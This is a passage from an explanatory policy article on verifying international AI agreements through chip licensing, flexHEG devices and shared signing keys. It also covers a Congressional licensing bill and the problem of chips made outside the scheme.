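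Rival governments would also have to trust the factory that makes the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six separate layers of checks on how countries use AI chips. Three rely on technology and three on people, such as whistleblowers. The paper lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for security features built into the chips. A government that suspects a hidden weakness in a rival's chips gains little from the signed messages those chips produce.

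Petrie and Aarne would publish the design of the guarantee processor and let each side take random samples apart to check them against the design. As with illegal missiles, if one processor in a hundred were flawed, inspectors would need about 230 samples for a 90 per cent chance of including a flawed one, and they would still have to recognise the flaw. Another precaution is to use guarantee processors from three manufacturers and accept any answer that two of them agree on.

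Baker and colleagues warn that countries might have to replace insecure AI chips, which would cost $3 billion for 100,000 chips at an illustrative price of $30,000 each. They therefore also consider separate devices, including some versions of flexHEG, that inspectors could attach to existing chips to read the data passing between them. With these devices, countries wouldn't have to replace the chips, but an attacker could disconnect the devices more easily.

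Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident hardware, comparable to the seals IAEA inspectors use, instead of tamper-proof hardware. That is a reasonable standard for a treaty under which inspectors regularly visit data centres, but it would do little to deter a smuggler who expects no inspections.

### Estimates from three months to eight years

The estimates below cover different devices and different stages of work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered one type of flexHEG. Ansari repeated an earlier estimate for meters and similar controls built into chips.

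| Source | Device | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie, 2024 | Licensing by firmware | 3 months for a first working version, 12 months to deploy |
| Petrie, 2024 | Licensing built into new chips | 2–4 years |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | One type of flexHEG | Under 2 years to design and test, before fitting it to existing chips |
| Petrie and Aarne, 2025 | FlexHEG added to existing chips or by firmware | 2–4 years if it is easy to integrate |
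| Petrie and Aarne, 2025 | FlexHEG built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips in advanced AI development |
| Ansari, 2026 | Controls built into chips | 1.5–4 years to develop, then about 4 to spread |

The shortest estimates assume the manufacturer helps, because only it can sign new firmware. The longest estimates include the time new chips take to replace old ones, so they are more useful for judging when a rule would affect most advanced AI work.

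Ansari's April 2026 review rated on-chip metering as needing research and found no working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail, which can help show what kind of work the chip is doing. Measuring power use is much easier than stopping a chip while its owner tries to keep it running. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that people could probably evade the technical layers until research advances.

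### Who should hold the keys

Whoever holds the licensing key can decide which chips run. Petrie would not give chipmakers this power, because a company may be reluctant to refuse its own customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body issue the licences, which would also let the issuer halt large AI projects in an emergency.

A single key would be an attractive target because a thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable every chip that depended on it. Backups protect against destruction, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. Foreign buyers would also worry about the government that held the key, especially after Ukraine's experience with Starshield.

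Several governments could share control of the chips if each held a key and the chips accepted a licence only when enough governments had signed it. The table shows the effect for five governments.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that block a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If one signature is enough, no government can shut down another's chips alone, but one lenient government can keep a smuggler's chips running. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips. Sharing the licensing key achieves little if the manufacturer alone holds the key for signing firmware, because someone with that key could remove the licence check.

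Changing the rules of a flexHEG raises similar problems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that all the main governments sign any new rules. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, which would stop an owner from keeping the old rules by ignoring an update. If the governments could not agree on the next version, a majority could extend the current one, so that a failed negotiation would not lock every chip.

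The majority rule reduces the risk of deadlock but does not remove it. With three governments, any two could refuse an extension and demand concessions from the third. A government that had secretly unlocked its own chips could gain even more by letting everyone else's expire. If the scheme instead let one government extend the rules alone, that government could agree to stricter rules in public and quietly renew the old ones for some of its own data centres.

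One safeguard is to always let small groups of chips run, so that owners would never lose all their computing power. But this safeguard only works if the permission is permanent, so if the permission contained a mistake, nobody could force owners to install a correction.

Licences could also help when a country says it has lost some chips but might have moved them to a secret data centre. Other governments would have less reason to worry if they could refuse to license those chips. They would still need proof that nobody had secretly issued a licence, which is harder to provide than proof that somebody had.

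Enforced rules might still make an agreement less stable than inspections alone. *International Security Applications* models two rival states that have agreed to limit AI. It gives the agreement a value of 1, winning an AI race a value of W, and losing or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. If p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to cheat wins if it does not, cheating is worth

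W × (1 − p) × q.

With W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.74. With W = 2, the threshold falls to 0.56. These values are guesses, but the model helps explain the danger of locks. If one state finds a way to unlock its chips, its rival's chips stay locked, which raises q. Under inspections alone, the rival could respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. Locks would be more useful if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, but the study does not treat this as plausible at present.

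### Foster's bill and the case against kill switches

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, has wanted licensing from the start. In May 2025, he planned a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed chips from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Preventing unlicensed chips from starting would be more complex than tracking, but Foster thought it was time to discuss it with manufacturers. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, addressed only tracking.

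In November 2026 Foster announced a stricter bill for the following year. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the bill would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting. That outline does not specify who would sign the licences, how long they would last or whether chips already sold would need them.

Nvidia opposes such controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers" (recounted in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026). The objection is strongest against a switch that responds to a remote command, because a hacker who learned the command could use it on every chip. An expiring licence has no such command, so a hacker could extend it but not end it early, as Zittrain argued about weapons.

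Blocking renewals for long enough would still act as a kill switch. Long licences, early renewal and delivery by hand reduce this risk, but do not protect a buyer from a government that refuses to renew. ActuIA's *Foster Bill* adds that chip designers would face higher costs and that other countries might reject the technology.

Nvidia's claims about what is technically possible need independent testing. Former congressional staff say the company told them in 2025 that locating its chips would require entirely new technology. Foster says its representatives later admitted, in private but never in writing, that they could do it. Licensing may still be harder than location, since a chip that must shut down against its owner's wishes needs much stronger protection than one that only has to answer a ping.

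### Older chips and other manufacturers

Manufacturers could add firmware licensing to many chips already in use through an update, but the owners would have to install it. A government could make the update a condition of future export licences, or the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Either condition would influence a cloud company that wants more chips, but not a smuggler, especially as Nvidia says it does not service restricted chips. An investigation by the research institute Epoch AI, which Petrie and Aarne cite, suggests that a generation of chips remains useful for advanced AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears, so unlicensed chips would lose much of their importance over time.

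New chips from manufacturers outside the scheme are a more lasting problem. American licences would not cover chips that the Chinese company Huawei designs and sells in China. In July 2025 Nvidia argued that smuggled chips made little sense for Chinese data centres, partly because Huawei's were available locally, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). A few months earlier, the historian Chris Miller had said that China could not make enough chips for its needs and depended heavily on Nvidia's, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). Both could be right, since Huawei may sell chips but not enough to meet demand. In October 2026 Nvidia called the known smuggling "a drop in the ocean" beside China's existing capacity. Nvidia benefits if Congress believes this, and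 the known cases show only the minimum amount of smuggling.

If Chinese chip production grows, refusing to license an American chip will affect a Chinese buyer less. Ansari warns that the dominance of a few manufacturers is ending and may be over by the time the controls are ready. An international agreement could also cover Chinese chips, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any state with its own factories could leave the agreement by making chips without the device. To detect this early, other countries would have to monitor the factories, as American inspectors once watched the gate of the missile plant at Votkinsk.
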